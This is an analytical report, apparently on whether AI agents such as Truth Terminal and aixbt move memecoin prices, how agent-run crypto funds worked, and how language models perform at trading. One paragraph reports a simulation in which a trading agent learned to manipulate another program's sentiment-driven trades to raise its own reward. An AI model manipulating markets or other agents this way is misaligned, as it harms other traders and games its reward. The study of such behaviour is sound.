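All this helps the case of people who think the Truth Terminal story was never about AI. Ettinger quotes one who wrote that the bot "didn't plan or manipulate anyone", that people had coached it into saying silly things, and that unrelated people then turned those remarks into a meme. They argue that no AI moved a market, because a human picked the output, a human asked the question and humans bought the token.

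Ayrey says he picked which of the model's drafts to use. How much this reduces the model's autonomy is uncertain, because it depends on the drafts he rejected, which only he saw.

A human, Ayrey, also asked the bot the question directly. An interviewer's question doesn't normally make the answer the interviewer's, but a language model is unusually sensitive to the text it has just been given, and this one had been given a lot of text about coins. Ayrey's having asked the question therefore counts strongly against the idea that the bot set out to promote GOAT, and less strongly against the idea that its answer mattered.

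The claim that humans bought is mostly right. Lazar describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them, and thinks trading bots on the messaging app Telegram were no doubt involved too. So some of the buying was probably automatic, though people had set up and funded the bots.

The premises largely hold, but the conclusion also requires that only something acting independently of people can move a market, which is false. A celebrity can send a price up even if a publicist writes the posts and arranges the question the celebrity answers. Influence depends on what would have happened otherwise, so if GOAT would have stayed cheap without the endorsement, the endorsement moved the price, however many people were involved. Lazar takes roughly this position. He says that the rise of Truth Terminal was "definitely not about AIs acting wholly autonomously",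 but still treats it as an early sign of what agents could do to markets.

The sceptics are right in the narrower sense that no AI moved this market by itself. Marino and Juels write that the agent increased the value of its GOAT holdings to over $1 million "via promotion", a description that leaves out the man who approved the promotion. His role matters a good deal in deciding who is responsible.

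The reply also leaves open what the model itself contributed. If Ayrey had secretly written the endorsement and posted it from the bot's account, buyers might have reacted the same way, since they could not have told the difference. The fall in price after the spelling mistake suggests that some of them bought because they believed a machine was writing the posts. If so, part of the effect came from the bot's reputation as an AI. The model's odd writing had helped build that reputation, but this part of the effect did not depend on the model having chosen that particular post.

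## How a post moves a token's price

A post affects a token's price only through the trades that follow it. After Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, some of its followers bought the token, their purchases raised the quoted price, and the rise attracted people who had never read the post. A public formula sets the price, so anyone can calculate how much a purchase changes it. It is much harder to tell how many people bought because of the post.

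### From the post to the first purchases

A post can move a token's price even if only a few followers buy. If an account has 50,000 followers and one in 500 of them spends one SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, the post brings in 100 SOL, which can raise a small token's price a lot. Truth Terminal's followers were unusually ready to buy, since many had waited months for it to name a token. They also had a reason to hurry, because each purchase raises the price for the next buyer.

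Programs do some of the early buying. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes "sniper" bots, which typically buy a new token within two seconds of its launch, and copy trading, a one-click service that repeats the trades of a chosen wallet. Anyone who copies an agent's wallet this way buys what the agent buys without needing to read its posts. The agent's purchase raises the price, and the copiers' purchases raise it further.

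The first trades also advertise the token. On Pump.fun, where GOAT began, each trade pushes the token's name onto the front page, where people who have never heard of the agent may notice it. Luo and colleagues describe "bump bots" that exploit this by repeatedly buying and selling the same amount, and "comment bots" that post excited messages about the token. Visitors can't easily tell whether the activity comes from an agent's followers or from software run by the token's creator.

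### What a purchase does to the price

Once a memecoin has left its launchpad, it usually trades in a liquidity pool. Many pools follow the constant-product rule, which *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) sets out formally. Ignoring fees, the amounts of the two assets in the pool must multiply to the same number before and after each trade. In a pool that pairs the token with SOL, the token's price is the amount of SOL divided by the number of tokens.

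For example, a pool might hold 1,000 SOL and 10 million tokens, out of a total supply of 1 billion tokens. The product of the two amounts is 10 billion, and the price is 0.0001 SOL per token. If someone adds 100 SOL, the pool has 1,100 SOL and must keep 10 billion ÷ 1,100, or 9,090,909 tokens. The buyer gets the other 909,091 at an average price of 0.00011 SOL. The price is then 1,100 ÷ 9,090,909, or 0.000121 SOL, 21% higher than before.

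| | SOL in pool | Tokens in pool | Price in SOL | Market capitalisation in SOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| After someone spends 100 SOL | 1,100 | 9,090,909 | 0.000121 | 121,000 |
| If someone instead sells 10 million tokens | 500 | 20,000,000 | 0.000025 | 25,000 |

A purchase that adds 10% to the pool's SOL raises the price by 21%, because it multiplies the amount of SOL by 1.1 and divides the number of tokens by 1.1. In general, a purchase equal to a fraction f of the pool's SOL multiplies the price by (1 + f)². Russell, the token that Truth Terminal briefly endorsed on 21 October 2024, rose 30%. If it traded in a single pool of this kind, that rise would have taken net purchases equal to about 14% of the pool's SOL. For a pool holding $100,000 of SOL, that is $14,000, which one trader could have supplied.

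The same purchase of 100 SOL added 21,000 SOL to the token's market capitalisation, because the new price applies to all 1 billion tokens, including the 99% that were not traded. GOAT could therefore reach a reported value of over $1 billion even if buyers had put in far less.

Holders who sell can receive much less than the paper value of their tokens. In the original pool, 10 million tokens have a paper value of 1,000 SOL. Selling them all at once doubles the number of tokens in the pool and halves the SOL, so the seller receives 500 SOL and the price falls by 75%. If the owners of all 990 million tokens outside the pool sold, they would receive a total of 990 SOL for tokens with a paper value of 99,000 SOL.

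The same trade moves the price less in a deeper pool. *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a deposit of a tenth of the reserve again raises the price by 21%, and notes that a pool ten times as deep would react much less. In a pool of 10,000 SOL and 100 million tokens, a purchase of 100 SOL raises the price by only 2%. An agent with a given number of followers willing to buy can therefore move the price of a newly launched token much more than that of a token with an established market.

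The formula also explains why followers race each other. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same post and buy the same token. Ana spends 100 SOL in the original pool, and Ben then spends another 100. Ana sells first and receives about 118 SOL, then Ben sells and receives about 82. Ana's gain of 18 SOL is exactly Ben's loss, since the token earned nothing in between, and their results differ only because of the order of their trades.

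### Bonding curves

Pump.fun's bonding curve applies the same rule to a pool that is partly imaginary. According to *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026), the curve starts as if it contained 30 SOL, which nobody has deposited, and about 1.073 billion tokens. Of these tokens, 793 million are for sale and 280 million exist only in the formula. The starting price is 0.000000028 SOL, which gives the full supply of 1 billion tokens a market capitalisation of 28 SOL.

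Buyers then add real SOL. Someone who spends 3 SOL at the start raises the price by 21%, which took 100 SOL in the pool above. When buyers have put in 85 SOL, the formula uses 115, so the price is (115 ÷ 30)², or about 14.7, times its starting level. The market capitalisation is then 411 SOL, and the token "graduates", which means that the 85 real SOL go into an ordinary pool with 207 million tokens that the launchpad had held back. Trading continues there at the same price.

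A holder can sell back to the curve at any time without finding a buyer, but *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) notes that the curve can pay out only the real SOL it has collected. Early profits therefore come from later buyers, as with Ana and Ben. Few tokens get far enough for this to matter much. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) studied launches between October and December 2024, the months of GOAT's rise, and reports that the share of new Pump.fun tokens that graduated stayed below 2%. A token created on the night of 10 October would normally have failed before graduating.

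### Why a rise can feed on itself

When enthusiasm pushes a company's share price too high, sceptics can compare the price with the company's profits. They can then sell their shares, or borrow shares and sell those, hoping to buy them back for less. *The price impact of tweets* (Yang, Fernandez-Perez and Indriawan, 2024) studied 2.18 million posts about a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Purchases moved the fund's price more when posts about it were more numerous or more cheerful, and the resulting error in the price took about two days to disappear.

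A memecoin has no profits, so a sceptic cannot show that any particular price is too high. Sceptics can also find it hard to bet against a new token. Traders can now bet against GOAT through perpetual futures, but a two-hour-old token usually has no such market. Holders can still sell, and the price can collapse as quickly as it rose, but it has no obvious level to return to.

The economist Robert Shiller offers an explanation of what moves prices without such an anchor. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), he argues that popular stories spread like diseases and change what people buy. Just as an epidemic grows while people catch the disease faster than others recover, a story grows while it reaches new people faster than others lose interest. Bitcoin is one of his main examples. On this account, an agent that posts dozens of times a day can keep a story in circulation after a human promoter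 would have run out of things to say. The story doesn't have to be true. For example, the popular story that Truth Terminal had created GOAT was false.

In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros describes how investors' beliefs move prices, which then change the situation the beliefs were about. He calls this loop reflexivity. In the 1960s, for example, some conglomerates used their overpriced shares to buy other companies, which raised the conglomerates' earnings per share and seemed to justify the price.

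GOAT had no earnings that a higher price could increase, but the higher price did make its story more newsworthy. It turned the tokens donated to Truth Terminal into a fortune, so the story was now about a bot close to becoming a millionaire instead of a bot that liked a joke.

Both theories are better at describing such a loop than at predicting one. Shiller's fits stories that spread and stories that die equally well, and Soros's doesn't predict when the loop will turn. *Is Dogecoin a Viable Investment?* (2022), a study of the oldest well-known memecoin, offers some statistical support for the loop. Rises in Dogecoin's price tended to follow earlier rises, and measures of investors' attention strongly predicted later returns. A self-feeding rise would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary news that takes a few days to reach everyone.

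### What people's posts do to prices

Researchers usually measure a post's effect with an event study. The researcher Lennart Ante explains in a blog post for the University of Oxford (2021) that this method compares an asset's return around an unexpected event with its historical average. The difference is the "abnormal return". If a token normally gains 0.1% in an hour but gains 5% in the hour after a post, its abnormal return is 4.9%.

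Ante applied the method to Elon Musk, whose jokes about Dogecoin had made traders watch his account closely. Blockchain Research Lab's *The "Musk Effect"* summarises the study, which covered 47 of Musk's posts about crypto. Prices and trading volumes rose abnormally after the posts. When Ante separated the coins, the average effect on price was statistically significant for Dogecoin but not for Bitcoin. Musk's posts did move Bitcoin's price, but the effects of positive and negative posts cancelled out in the average.

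The results show that one account can move a large memecoin within hours, but they apply only loosely to agents. Musk was one of the world's richest people and ran Tesla, which had invested in Bitcoin, so a trader could reasonably treat his post as a clue to what he or Tesla would do next. Truth Terminal had no company and only a few gifts in its wallet, so traders could learn little from its endorsement except that other traders would see it.

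The measured effect of ordinary users' posts is much smaller. *Twitter-Based Attention and the Cross-Section of Cryptocurrency Returns*, by Maître, Pugachyov and Weigert, covers 165 large cryptocurrencies from 2018 to 2022 and compares each coin's daily number of posts with its average over the previous 30 days. An increase of one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary jump in attention, was associated with an extra return of 0.70% on the same day and 0.11% on the next. The same-day figure is hard to interpret because people also post about a coin after its price has risen. The next-day figure avoids most of that problem.

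Maître and colleagues found that the whole effect came from users' posts. Posts from a coin's official account predicted improvements to its software but not its returns. This suggests that praise from an outsider matters more to traders than praise from the issuer. Truth Terminal was, at least formally, an outsider to GOAT. Unlike the gains in the stock fund, these gains did not reverse over the following days, and the researchers suspect this is because cryptocurrencies are hard to bet against.

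Tokens promoted by crypto influencers tend to rise briefly and then fall, so buyers who hold them tend to lose money. The Kelley School of Business at Indiana University describes research by Merkley, Pacelli, Piorkowski and Williams on about 36,000 posts by 180 prominent crypto influencers, covering more than 1,600 tokens over the two years to December 2022. The tokens gained an average of 1.83% in the first day, but were down 2.24% after ten days and 6.53% after 30 days. The losses were largest when the influencer claimed to be an expert and had many followers. Crypto prices fell heavily in 2022, so some of the 30-day loss might have happened without the posts, but most of the first-day gain had disappeared within five days.

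The lack of a reversal in one study doesn't necessarily conflict with the large losses in the other. Maître and colleagues picked the biggest coins of 2017 and measured general chatter, while the influencer study covered many small tokens and followed specific recommendations for a month. Agents that promote memecoins are much more like the influencers.

### Bots and later returns

In *Social media engagement and cryptocurrency performance*, Yale researchers Qureshi and Zaman (2023) examined whether early excitement about a token predicts its performance over the following year. They collected 1.36 million posts that 129,071 users wrote about 48 tokens in each token's first month. The tokens launched between 2019 and 2021, and each aimed to raise at least $1 million. The researchers measured engagement as the number of likes, shares and replies per follower per post. For example, 200 likes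 on ten posts from an account with 1,000 followers would give a score of 0.02.

Tokens with very low scores did badly, presumably because nobody cared about them. Tokens with very high scores also did badly, which Qureshi and Zaman attribute to automated accounts inflating the numbers. When they measured bot posts directly, they found that tokens with more bot posts generally had lower returns afterward. Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* gives the example of KRYPTO, a video game token that had the most buzz of the 48. It was up as much as 49% after two months but later fell below its starting price.

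This doesn't show that the bots caused the losses. The backers of a weak token have more reason to pay for fake popularity, so bots may be a sign of a token that would have failed anyway. The sample is small, and much of it comes from a booming market in which one token gained more than 24,500% in a year. The bots also lacked the followings that Truth Terminal and aixbt had, so the result may not apply to agents.

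### What aixbt's record shows

There may be no event study of an agent's posts comparable to Ante's work on Musk. The available evidence is mainly price charts, a dashboard and traders' own tests. GOAT's rise and Russell's 30% are single cases, and people know about them because the prices went up.

The most quoted figures concern aixbt, an agent that comments on the crypto market. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate*, aixbt had promoted 416 tokens by early January 2025, and 48% of them had gone up, with an average return of 19%. BeInCrypto credits the numbers to Sentient Market, a site run by the research firm Decentralised.co. The firm launched its aixbt tracker on 18 December 2024, according to its posts preserved in SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of DCo's profile on X / Twitter*.

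The count covers picks "to date", when aixbt was less than three months old. BeInCrypto gives no fixed holding period, so a token mentioned in November may have had weeks to rise and one mentioned in January only hours. It also doesn't compare the picks with the market, which is a serious omission because agent tokens were near the top of a boom. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* puts the sector's total value at about $20 billion on 6 January, roughly three months after GOAT's launch, and at $11.3 billion about a week later. Agent tokens picked at random in November might well have gained more than 19% by early January, and a count taken a week later would probably have looked much worse.

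The results behind the average must also have been uneven. If the 52% of tokens that didn't rise lost 20% each, the others must have gained about 61% each on average to bring the overall figure to 19%. A few very large gains could account for most of that, and a follower who bought only some of the picks could easily have missed them. BeInCrypto also discusses the 19% as if it covered only the successful picks. If it does, the average over all 416 could have been negative.

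CryptoRank describes a separate test in which a trader followed 117 of aixbt's picks over a short period and earned an average of 24.18%. The market was weak that week, which provides a rough comparison. This is somewhat better evidence, but it is one trader's account of one week. It also can't separate aixbt's skill at finding good tokens from its power to push them up, so it doesn't establish that agents move prices.

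Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, looked more directly at price movements around a week of aixbt's posts. Khemani concluded that the jumps were real, especially for AI tokens with a market capitalisation below $100 million, and that most tokens returned to normal trading within hours. Both findings fit how liquidity pools set prices, since smaller tokens tend to have shallower pools and a brief burst of buying soon runs out. Human influencers' posts produce a similar pattern, but more slowly.

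The most dramatic rise that week is harder to attribute to aixbt. A token called PIPPIN rose more than 600% after the agent mentioned it on 9 January, but the token's founder had recently announced a new software framework. Khemani thinks the post made traders aware of the announcement, though they may also have been learning of it elsewhere at the same time. In another case, aixbt posted about a token called MIRA while its market capitalisation was climbing from nothing to $70 million within hours. The agent apparently draws on what crypto traders are already discussing, so it will often mention tokens that are already rising. A chart that begins at the moment of the post will then make it look as if the agent caused a rise that was already under way.

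*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trading program learned to exploit this kind of influence. The program could place posts in the feed of a second program, which traded on the sentiment of what it read. Through trial and error, the first program learned to move prices in ways that increased its own rewards. But the experimenters had built the second program to react to posts, whereas real traders can ignore an agent, or buy early and sell to its more trusting followers.

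### Did the endorsement cause GOAT's rise?

GOAT would almost certainly not have existed without Truth Terminal, whose post about an imaginary species gave the token its name. It is unclear whether GOAT would have stayed cheap without the bot's endorsement. Traders had been looking for a token to attach to the bot since July, and they might have settled on GOAT anyway. The token's price history can't resolve this, because an event study compares a price with its normal behaviour, and GOAT was only about two hours old when the endorsement appeared, too new to have a normal pattern.

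Marc Andreessen's fame helped. His grant had given the bot much of its audience three months earlier, and the post that spread the story beyond crypto on 15 October featured his name prominently. GOAT was already worth over $150 million the day before that post, so the post can't explain the early rise, but it could have contributed to the later one.

Whether purchases resulting from such help count as part of the endorsement's effect depends on why people helped. They count if someone with a large following spread the story because the bot had endorsed GOAT, but not if that person already owned GOAT and would have promoted it anyway. The second case applies at least partly to the early buyers who coaxed the bot into discussing the token, since they were already working to make GOAT succeed and got the endorsement through that work. A token with less determined owners might have gained much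 less from the same endorsement.

A rising market explains little of GOAT's rise in the first week. Bitcoin rose by roughly half between 10 October and GOAT's peak on 17 November, helped by the American election. GOAT's value went from $4,000 to over $300 million in six days, which no general rise could produce. The market may have contributed more to the later climb from $500 million to the peak, a less than threefold increase over four weeks.

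The best reason for caution in crediting Truth Terminal with moving prices is that very few of the thousands of tokens people made in its honour became known. At a 2% graduation rate, up to 20 of every 1,000 launches would graduate without the bot's help, and people could later credit the bot for any of them. Judging its influence would require knowing how many tokens it praised and what happened to all of them. The tokens it didn't praise generally failed, which suggests that a connection with the bot was not enough by itself and makes it more likely that its endorsement added something.

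The fall in GOAT's price after the spelling mistake, when some traders began to doubt that a machine was writing the posts, also suggests that the posts affected the price. Together with the short-lived jumps after aixbt's posts and the first-day gains after human influencers' posts, it makes a real effect on GOAT's early price likely. The size of that effect is unknown. The peak of over $1 billion doesn't measure it, because that peak came five weeks later, after a great deal of other publicity.

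### What a proper test would need

Research on American politicians shows one way to measure how posts move prices. *Using Social Media to Identify the Effects of Congressional Viewpoints* (Bianchi, Gomez Cram and Kung, 2021) examined 11,602 posts in which members of Congress gave opinions about 454 companies, and found that supportive posts raised share prices and critical posts lowered them. The study measured prices in the minutes around each post, because other news was unlikely to keep arriving in the same few minutes. It also checked that prices had not already been drifting in the same direction, and controlled for other news using a database with exact times. As placebos, it used posts that only seemed to mention a company, such as a senator's post about heading to Bridgeville for "Apple Scrapple".

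A study of agents could copy most of this, and its data would be better in one respect, because the blockchain records every trade in a pool and the wallet that made it. Researchers could check whether the same wallets kept buying just before an agent's posts, which would suggest that someone knew the posts were coming. They would have to include every token the agent mentioned, along with similar tokens it didn't mention, matched by age, pool size and recent price rise. Without matching on recent price rise, an agent that only posts about already popular tokens would seem to have made them popular.

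Bianchi and colleagues had thousands of posts, and any study of agents would also need a large number. If a token's price typically swings by 10% in an hour for unrelated reasons, researchers would need about 200 independent posts for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2%. Truth Terminal made far fewer endorsements than that. In early 2025 aixbt was posting at about ten minutes past every hour, which would produce 200 posts in just over a week. Posts so close together are not fully independent, but the fixed schedule helps because the agent did not choose the minute of each post in response to a price.

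An operator could also delay each post by a random number of minutes. Any price jump that shifted with the delay would have to come from the post, since the other possible causes are unrelated to the delay. Researchers should track the price for at least 30 days, as the influencer study did, and calculate what a follower could have sold for, given the depth of the pool.

Even that design couldn't separate the effect of an AI running the account from the effect of the account's popularity. To do that, researchers would have to compare agents with human promoters who had similar audiences and praised similar tokens, or find more cases like the spelling mistake, when traders changed their minds about who was writing.

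## Funds and tokens built around agents

People who buy a token because an agent praised it rely on later buyers for their profit. In late 2024, several projects offered funds whose trades an agent would choose, which sounded like a more solid investment. Such a fund has a treasury, a pool of assets that the project says the agent manages. The public can buy the fund's token, which looks like a stake in the agent's trading.

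An agent fund's token usually isn't like a share in an ordinary mutual fund, which buys back its shares at the value of the assets behind them. If a mutual fund holds $10 million and has issued a million shares, nobody will sell a share for much less than $10, because the fund will pay that. Yu and colleagues, whose survey is the main source of data on agent funds, found no reliable mechanism that passes a treasury's gains on to token holders, who profit only if someone pays more for the token than they did.

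Axelrod, which launched on Virtuals, is an extreme case. Its makers call it an "agentic quant fund platform", and it had 28,189 token holders, but its known treasury wallet never held more than $2,244, or about eight cents per holder.

### From token launch to trade

ai16z, the project that became ElizaOS, funded its treasury through its own token, which it launched on Solana in October 2024. The Block describes the plan as a venture-style fund in which an AI agent would take over decisions that human committees normally make. When the agent's model chose to swap one token for another, a trading plugin passed the order to Jupiter, a service that routes trades through Solana's exchanges.

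The developers told Yu and colleagues that the goal was "aggregating alpha", meaning earning returns above the market's. The agent would combine social media sentiment, blockchain data and private information to find small memecoins before other traders did. Its three largest holdings were the tokens degenai, fxn and ai16z itself. A treasury that holds its own token looks more valuable whenever excitement about the project raises the token's price, regardless of how well the agent has traded.

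On Virtuals, the creator registers an agent as a unique blockchain record with its own wallet. The agent's token then goes on sale along a bonding curve, as on Pump.fun, but buyers pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's currency. The agent acts through software called GAME, in which a planner picks a specialised worker for each goal. The worker then runs a series of functions, which can include trading if the developer chooses. A contributor to Virtuals told Yu and colleagues that most agents were basic connections to outside services, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level".

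Anyone who wants an agent token on Virtuals must first get VIRTUAL, the platform's currency, so VIRTUAL benefits from enthusiasm for any agent, good or bad. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Virtuals accounted for about 90% ($409 million) of the market capitalisation of 13 agent projects with listed tokens. Most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

aixbt, the market commentator, also launched on Virtuals but sells something different. CoinGecko's *AIXBT Price* describes its token as giving access to the platform's research tools, such as a dashboard of market trends and AI models that answer questions. That makes it closer to a membership card than to a share. Yu and colleagues found only $3,393 in aixbt's treasury in November 2025, when the token had 421,080 holders. Demand for the tools could in principle support a price, but evidently not the price at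 the peak, which valued the billion tokens at about $943 million. By late November 2026 they were worth $12.1 million, a fall of 98.7%.

### What buyers paid for each dollar in the treasury

Yu and colleagues compared the peak market capitalisation of ten agent tokens with the peak size of their treasuries. Six of the ten show the range of results.

| Project | Peak market capitalisation | Peak treasury | Ratio |
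|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,112 |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,193 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275.0 million | $171,956 | 1,599 |
| ai16z | $2.72 billion | $22.96 million | 118 |
| TOPKEK | $2.31 million | $1.45 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.11 million | $1.07 million | 1.04 |

The study's text gives both Axelrod and Vader AI ratios above 10,000, but by its own figures only Axelrod's is that high. The error matters little because Vader AI's ratio of 5,193 is still extremely high. For nearly all the agents, the treasury peaked after the token, so the ratio was probably even higher on the day the token peaked.

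For comparison, the study cites established crypto lending and exchange services, whose tokens are worth less than the assets in their systems. Most of those assets are customers' deposits, so the comparison favors the older services. Listed companies that hold cryptocurrency are a better match, and their shares trade at one to three times the value of their holdings.

The ai16z agent's trading could not have mattered much to buyers. Even if the agent had doubled the treasury at its largest, the gain would have equalled less than 1% of the token's peak value. Buyers were paying for the software's reputation, for the story of an AI investor, or for the chance to sell to someone else at a higher price.

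In April 2026, Burwick Law filed a class action in New York alleging that Shaw Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had marketed as autonomous. The suit also accused them of diluting holders when the project replaced the ai16z token with a new one. According to ElizaOS (2026), a core developer called the suit meritless and said the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised. Working code would not prove that the software chose the trades.

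No court ruled on the claim. Walters said on X that it was "ridiculous" but that the project couldn't afford to fight it, The Block reported. The holders who received the last of the treasury therefore got it by suing rather than by redeeming their tokens. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* puts the value of the old ai16z token at about $305,000.

### Ten projects out of 1,900

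Yu and colleagues began with 1,900 AI-themed crypto projects that had a recorded market value and 182 that had raised venture capital. They kept those that ran on open blockchains, invested money or gave investment advice, and were marketed as using AI. They then chose ten of the remaining 1,035, favouring the largest of each type. The researchers acknowledge that ten hand-picked projects can't show what share of all agents trade.

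The three that actively traded pooled funds were Axelrod, ai16z and Alpha Arena. Only two of the ten, Axelrod and ai16z, were agent funds with a public token, because Alpha Arena is a contest in which the startup Nof1 gives language models its own money to trade, and it has no token for the public to buy. Of the seven besides these three, Axal and Giza put customers' money into services that pay a yield, and five gave advice or simulated trades. *Toward Web 4.0* cites a larger survey in which trading projects were also a minority. Ante sorted 306 agent projects and found that 44% were about memes and sentiment, while 13% were about trading and analytics.

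### How the study computes gains

Yu and colleagues studied profits and losses in a different group, made up of 11 Solana projects with known treasuries and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. Seven of the projects ran on ElizaOS. The other four included Truth Terminal, and the researchers treated GOAT as its token. They left out Virtuals agents because the VIRTUAL in a wallet could be meant for any of those agents. The results therefore exclude aixbt's holders, who outnumber those of any project in the group.

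The researchers had each wallet's balance at the end of each day and each token's median price that day. They counted any increase in a balance as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale. They matched each sale with the oldest tokens still in the wallet and valued unsold tokens at the latest price.

Suppose a wallet gains 100 tokens on Monday at $1 and another 100 on Tuesday at $3, then loses 150 on Friday at $2. The method treats the first 100 as sold for a profit of $100 and the next 50 as sold for a loss of $50, so the realised gain is $50. The last 50 cost $150. If the price has since dropped to 50 cents, they are worth $25, an unrealised loss of $125, which leaves the wallet down $75 in total.

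Daily balances don't capture trades opened and closed on the same day. A sniper bot that sells an hour after a launch shows no change in balance and therefore no profit, although such bots are among the most likely to profit. Someone who buys in the first minute and holds overnight appears to have paid the day's median price, which may be many times what they actually paid. Both problems understate early traders' gains.

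The method cannot distinguish Truth Terminal's gifts from purchases, and it also cannot identify a founder's allocation or a transfer between two wallets with the same owner. Yu and colleagues do not describe removing exchange wallets, each of which can hold the tokens of thousands of customers. These gaps greatly affect the totals.

### What holders gained and lost

At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were up $34.3 million in total and the token holders were down $191.7 million. Of the holders' wallets, 62.2% had lost money, 28% had gained and the rest had exactly broken even. The tokens had fallen 93% on average from their peaks. The table gives the holders' results, and most of its totals are calculated from each project's average.

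| Project | Wallets | Combined gain or loss | Median wallet | Wallets at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 66.6% |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 53.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 65.8% |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$23.7 million | −$1.85 | 63.5% |
| ICM | 20,745 | −$15.0 million | −$21.05 | 76.2% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | 78.1% |
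| Five smaller projects | 33,793 | −$15.2 million | $0 to −$10.07 | 37.2% to 83.7% |

Aiccelerate DAO accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million loss, although it had only 1% of the wallets. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. If people had paid that money, someone would have received it, but no Aiccelerate wallet in the study gained more than $28,900, and the project's treasury never held more than $172,000. Same-day traders and the project's backers may have taken some of it. But even the token's peak market capitalisation of $275 million could have been reached with much less real spending. More likely, some large wallets received tokens without buying them, and the method recorded a high purchase price that nobody had paid.

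The overall loss of $191.7 million is also a poor estimate of what the public lost because it is the difference between two much larger figures, roughly $2.2 billion of gains and $2.4 billion of losses. An error of 9% in either could reduce it to zero.

Yu and colleagues call the treasuries' $34.3 million a paper gain that the treasuries "retain", but ai16z's treasury, the largest whose size they report, held only $138,957 in November 2025. Most of that treasury's recorded profit must have come from tokens that had already left the wallet. The method counts those tokens as sold even if the project only moved them elsewhere.

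The fall in prices is the most reliable result because it doesn't depend on working out who bought what. During the study period, SOL fell 54% from peak to trough, while the average agent token fell 93% from its peak. These are worst-case losses, since most buyers didn't buy at the peak.

The typical wallet lost very little money, with a median loss of $3.93 for ai16z and less than two cents for GOAT. Some of the losing wallets had probably received a few free tokens that then fell in value. According to the body of the paper, the top 1% of profitable wallets captured 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. The abstract describes this group as "the top 1% of wallets", but its 2,590 wallets are only 0.28% of the total, so the gains were even more concentrated than the abstract suggests.

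The study also gives two figures for holders' peak paper wealth, $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. It puts the peak for ai16z alone at $2.45 billion, so the lower figure may cover only ai16z and the higher one all 11 projects.

### Why GOAT's holders came out ahead

GOAT's holders were up $24.1 million in total even though 53.8% of their wallets had lost money. The average wallet gained $84 but the median lost a cent, because a few people bought when GOAT was worth almost nothing. The most profitable 1% of winning wallets, about 1,030, took 78% of the gains.

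This total is also uncertain because one wallet shows a loss of $96.8 million. Without that wallet, the combined gain would be about $121 million. No single GOAT wallet gained more than $7 million, so the wallet with the large loss may well belong to an exchange holding its customers' coins.

The profits of GOAT's holders don't measure Truth Terminal's ability to invest, because the bot managed no money for them. Its treasury showed a loss while they were ahead, and Aiccelerate's treasury made a profit while its holders lost money. The treasury and the holders owned different things, so their results could differ.

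### Can language models trade?

The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that successful agents had needed people with trading experience behind them. Both teams have a reason to blame poor results on the agents' builders rather than on their own platforms, but several trading tests in 2026 support the claim that LLMs trade poorly on their own.

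The test closest to the agents in this report used real money and memecoins. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 vaults that users funded with ether in February and March. In each vault, the model Qwen3-235B decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait, choosing among 12 tokens. After three weeks, the median vault had less than half its money left, and 16.2% of vaults were in profit. Users still withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, and, as with the token holders, a minority did much better than the rest.

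Barton and colleagues built these agents, which makes their unflattering results more credible. Their second fleet, which mostly traded with pretend money at live prices from June to August, did worse than comparable human traders. Over one week, 15% of its active accounts made money, against 53% of the humans'. They also replayed 416 situations to three leading models, including Claude Fable 5, and could not detect a difference in the quality of their decisions. Paying for a better model seems to have helped little, at least for decisions over such short periods.

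Losses could still reflect bad markets or high fees, so a good test should separate these from the agents' skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models a total of 91 times across three periods of the American stock market: a rally, a long decline and a crash. Wang calculated how much of each return an investor could have earned by holding the market and common styles of stock, such as fast-growing companies. In the median run, this share was 78%. No run showed a statistically significant return from picking stocks. When Wang compared each decision with the same decision for a random stock from the same industry, the agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

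Wang also shows how a careless test can produce a false profit. One simple trading rule is to buy a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. If the test matches news to prices by date, a headline from 4:05 p.m. counts towards a trade at that day's 4 p.m. close, and the rule earns 0.32% per trade. When the test uses only news published before each trade, the rule loses 0.067%. Anyone who uses past performance to sell an agent could make this mistake without noticing.

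Some results look better for the models. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports a test by Tsinghua University researchers in which Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 85.3% on Chinese stocks from the start of 2024 to April 2026, while the main index rose 36.9%. Another model, Kimi, lost 24.2%. According to Wang, a similar study of Chinese stocks attributed most of the models' returns to the market and to styles of stock. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) mentions a test in which Claude beat human traders 76% of the time, though with "a catch". Beating other traders is also easier than beating the market, since many of them lag behind it.

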